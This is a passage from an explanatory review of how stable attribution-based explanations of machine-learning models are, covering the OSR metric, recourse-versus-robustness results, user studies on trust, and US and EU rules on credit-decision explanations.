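Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average Euclidean distance between the attribution of $x$ and the attributions of images in $S$. Lower values mean more stable explanations.

They produce such images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. The "real" images are about 1,500 copies of a single picture, and an extra term in the generator's loss controls the class score. Each picture needs its own GAN, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

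The experiment used two networks for each of three data sets, one well trained and one whose training stopped after one or two passes through the data.

| Data set | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 57% |
| Chest X-rays | 95% | 77% |

Kiourti and colleagues reason that a measure of the attribution method should rank the methods in the same order on both networks. An older measure, which compares an image with nearby training images of the same class, ranked them differently. It ranked integrated gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the bad one, and guided backpropagation third on one X-ray network and last on the other. OSR gave the same order on both networks for every data set.

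That is a real difference between the two measures, but it doesn't show that OSR isolates the method's faults. A network can give two inputs the same score but behave differently around each. The points $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1.00)$ have the same output under $\max(x_1,x_2)$, so they count as similar for any $\delta$. The gradient changes by 1.41 between them, and OSR would count this change as a fault of the gradient method, even though the method is correct at both points. Requiring similar gradients as well as similar outputs would fix this, but then the plain gradient would be stable by definition.

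The limit on the output is also loose. The published examples use $\delta=5$, which the researchers say they deliberately set high. If the other class scores stay the same, a drop of 5 lowers the network's confidence from 99.9 to 87 per cent. When the output drops this much, methods whose scores add up to the output, such as integrated gradients, must produce scores that differ by at least 0.09 in Euclidean distance for a CIFAR-10 image. The scores from plain gradients and SmoothGrad do not have to change, which gives these methods an advantage on this metric.

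OSR also depends on how the GAN fails to imitate its training data, which consists of 1,500 identical copies of the original picture. If it imitated them perfectly, it would return the original every time and OSR would be zero for every deterministic method. The printed loss for the class score also contradicts the definition of $S$, since it penalises an image whose score has dropped by less than $\delta$ and stops penalising it once the drop reaches $\delta$. The researchers report that their images stay within the limit, so either the formula contains a misprint or the rest of the loss keeps the score from dropping too far.

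*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed measures that compare the change in an explanation with the change in the model's output or its internal representation. These measures came before OSR, so Kiourti and colleagues overstate its novelty when they call it the first metric to address the confusion between method and network. They also tested OSR only on images.

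The researchers tested accuracy by setting random groups of pixels to a baseline value and checking whether the pixels' total attribution matched the drop in the class score. Integrated gradients and gradient × input did well although they were among the least stable methods, while SmoothGrad was the second most stable and did worst. The researchers ask whether stability and accuracy are at odds, but the test itself may explain part of the gap. For MNIST the baseline is black, so blacking out a pixel that is already black changes nothing. Gradient × input gives such a pixel a score of zero, but SmoothGrad can give it a high one because it doesn't measure the effect of blacking out a pixel.

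### Stable explanations that are useless or misleading

A program that named debt as the main reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Its local Lipschitz estimate and OSR would both be zero, and its top-k overlap would be 100 per cent.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore require that clearly different cases get different explanations, in addition to the usual requirement that similar cases get similar ones. A case here means an input together with its output. The added requirement matters when an altered photograph looks like the original but gets the wrong label. A method that gives both photographs the same map looks stable but conceals the model's mistake. Schuster and Boge cite an earlier test in which several kinds of saliency map looked very similar for trained networks and for networks with random weights. Such maps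 can't depend much on what the network has learned.

The second requirement needs exceptions. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, which breaks the requirement even though the explanation is exactly right. Schuster and Boge allow for such cases by letting some different cases share an explanation, with tolerances that depend on the context. They also want several methods with the same goal to agree before anyone trusts an explanation. The methods need the same goal because correct explanations can disagree when they measure different things, as the gradient and the Shapley values of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ do.

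A saliency map can vary properly between images, stay stable, and still point to the wrong region. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* to training methods that only keep maps steady under attack, since the network could still rely on the background. Their method adds a penalty when the map differs from a reference mask that marks the meaningful part of the image. They report better accuracy under attack, with 16 per cent more training time. But a network can learn to produce an acceptable map without relying on the marked region, so the map alone is poor evidence that the training worked. A better test would be to cover the background and check whether the prediction stays the same.

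### Why useful advice sometimes has to jump

Some explanations are unstable because they are useful. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, study recourse, which means changing a decision by changing one's own features. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points every person who could get a good enough result towards a change that would achieve it:

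$$\phi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0,$$

where $y$ is an input that the person can reach and that gives a good enough result. Only the direction of the scores matters, not their size. If no reachable change would help, the scores can be anything.

Their Theorem 3 states that there is always some continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous, meaning free of jumps. It has four conditions:

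- People can change their inputs by up to some distance $\delta>0$. They may be free to change anything, or limited to a few features or to certain directions.
- Whether a result is good enough depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
- For at least one starting output, staying put is not good enough but moving to some other output is.
- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than $\delta$ along which people are allowed to move.

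The simplest example is $f(x)=x^2$. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1, can change $x$ by up to 2, and uses the sign of the attribution score to decide which way to move. Moving left works for any $x$ up to 0.75, because going from 0.75 to −1.25 raises the output from 0.5625 to 1.5625. By symmetry, moving right works for any $x$ at or above −0.75. Only a move to the left works below −0.75, so the score must be negative there, and it must be positive above 0.75. A continuous score must therefore equal zero somewhere between them. At that point the person can't tell from the score which way to move, even though either direction would work.

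SmoothGrad's score for this model is $2x$, which is continuous and fails only at $x=0$. The theorem still matters because the advice reverses around that point, from "decrease" at −0.01 to "increase" at 0.01. The conflict also depends on what changes people can make. If a person could change $x$ by only 0.5, moving left would work only below −0.75 and moving right only above 0.75. The score could then pass through zero between those values, where neither move works.

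The same shape appears in an ordinary task. Fokkema and colleagues use a program that accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. When the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero, so the saliency map is blank, even though darkening the background would get the picture accepted. For one rejected picture, none of the methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, gave usable directions for getting it accepted.

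Credit decisions can work this way too. The earlier decision tree approves anyone who earns more than \$40,000 or owes less than \$12,000. Suppose two applicants each owe \$13,000, and one earns \$39,100 while the other earns \$38,900. The smallest change that gets the first approved is about \$900 more income. For the second, it is about \$1,000 less debt. The \$200 difference in income changes the advice from earning more to owing less, and both pieces of advice are correct.

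Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears if people only want the favourable class, they face no constraints, and the set of accepted inputs is convex (a straight line between any two accepted inputs never leaves the set). Pointing to the nearest accepted input is then both recourse sensitive and continuous. The accepted set is convex for linear models but not for the loan tree. An applicant with high income and high debt and one with low income and low debt are both accepted, but someone halfway between them may be refused.

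When the two goals conflict, the researchers would put recourse first. They also suggest giving people a set of options instead of one. Both loan applicants would then learn that they could either earn more or owe less, by slightly different amounts.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested a related idea, explanations that give a range of values instead of a single one. Only the ranges significantly increased participants' reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features. The result is limited support for the remedy, because more reliance helps only if the AI is right, and a range for one change differs from a list of alternatives.

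### Attackers and measurement errors

An attacker needs control over the input, a way to see how the explanation responds, and a reason to change the explanation while leaving the prediction alone. These conditions rarely occur together. Measurement error can change an explanation without any of them, but it isn't chosen to produce the worst case.

| Reader | Possible harm | Likely cause | What to measure |
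|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Works on the wrong problem before applying again | Rounding, typing errors, small real differences | How often realistic errors change the main reasons |
| Auditor | Misses a model's reliance on race or gender | A company that wants to pass the audit | The worst case, including changes to the model and the background records |
| Doctor | Examines or samples the wrong tissue | Scanner noise or bias, occasionally tampering | How often repeat scans disagree, and the worst case if tampering is possible |
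| Security analyst | Investigates the wrong part of an attack | An intruder who controls the traffic | The worst case within what the intruder can change |

An applicant has little reason to attack an explanation, since changing the decision would be worth more. The danger is an accidental change that nobody notices. The genetic search on photographs of faces showed that worst pairs can be extremely rare among random changes, but a lender that sends many refusals can still encounter them. If a rounding error would have changed the main reason given in one refusal in 10,000, a lender that sends a million refusals will send a hundred such letters.

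A company under audit has a motive to make its model's explanations look acceptable, but it rarely needs to alter individual records to do so. Hancox-Li describes the moral hazard of choosing, among equally accurate models, the one whose explanations look most acceptable. An auditor who tests only how explanations respond to small input changes would miss this selection.

Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a pathology image that a model correctly classifies as malignant. If the attribution map would have highlighted a different area in a visually identical image, a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy could sample the wrong place. A second scan would probably reveal random noise from the scanner, but a systematic bias adds the same distortion every time, so repeat scans on the same machine could agree and still mislead the doctor. Comparing scans from two machines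 would be a better check.

The argument for a worst-case search is clearest for the security analyst, because an intruder controls much of the traffic, may be able to test a similar model, and gains time if the alert points the analyst to the wrong features.

### Whether people notice

Most people who rely on an explanation see only one, so they cannot tell that a nearly identical input would have produced a different one. Experiments on inconsistency have to show people several explanations.

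The closest evidence is in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025). Educators rated the importance of consistency at 3.7 out of 5 for a private tutor, 4.5 for a middle-school teacher and 4.8 for a school principal. They then saw explanations with small differences, explanations with large differences, and finally different predictions. Their trust in the models fell at each stage, but it stayed level when the same reasoning came from human teaching assistants. People may therefore expect more consistency from software than from each other.

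*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) showed participants a model as it learned over five rounds. In one version, explanations highlighted the two most relevant pixels and settled on the correct rule from the fourth round. With these explanations, 65 per cent of participants answered yes to a question about trusting the model, almost double the share in a version without explanations. Because the explanations became consistent and correct at the same time, it is unclear from this result whether participants responded to the consistency or the correctness.

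Other evidence suggests that people judge an explanation by whether it fits what they already believe. In *Trusting the Explainers* (2022), 21 educators ranked the features they thought separated passing students from failing ones, then tended to trust whichever explanation method agreed with them. If this holds more widely, people will accept a changed explanation if it is plausible and doubt a correct one that surprises them.

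Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that explanations can mislead experts about whether to trust a model for bail decisions. The 41 experts considered the model untrustworthy when they understood how it worked, but many said they would deploy it after seeing explanations that left out race and gender. This was not input instability, because the researchers chose the explanations deliberately and the explanations described the whole model. But the result shows what an attacker could gain by removing a sensitive feature from an explanation.

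Noticing an inconsistency may not prompt people to check, either. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants read incorrect chatbot answers with a consistent explanation, an inconsistent one or none. Their responses differed across the three conditions on most measures, but not significantly in how often they clicked on the sources or how long they took.

None of these experiments used a pair of inputs found by searching for the largest change in explanation. In the user study in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students did rate saliency maps for trust, but they compared maps from differently trained networks on the same image. A direct test would show one group an image and its map, show another group the altered image and its map, and compare the two groups' decisions.

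### What the law requires

When US lenders refuse credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the specific, principal reasons. Under its official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The commentary doesn't require a particular method for selecting them, but one it accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. For a linear scorecard, this gives the same ranking as Shapley values with the average applicant as the baseline.

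The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ruled in 2022 that these duties also apply to lenders that use AI, even if another company supplied the model, as FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* reports. According to Sumability's *CFPB Issues New Guidance Requiring AI Credit Decision Explainability*, the bureau also said that lenders had to name the specific behaviour rather than give a vague reason such as "purchasing history".

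The bureau has since amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. None of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notices. However, one removes the "effects test", which covered policies that were neutral as written but harmed a protected group. If explanations turned out to be less stable for one group than for another, that difference alone would now be a weak basis for a complaint under the regulation.

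These rules don't require explanations to be stable. The two applicants in the first section's loan table, whose incomes differed by a hundred dollars, could lawfully receive letters with different main reasons as long as each letter was accurate. Differences caused by sampling noise would probably be harder to defend. If a second SHAP run on the same record ranks a different feature first, the lender has little basis for calling the first run's top feature the principal reason.

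Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform robustly, but it does not cover the explanations people receive. A court might decide that an explanation that changes with a rounding error is not meaningful, but the Act sets no test for this.
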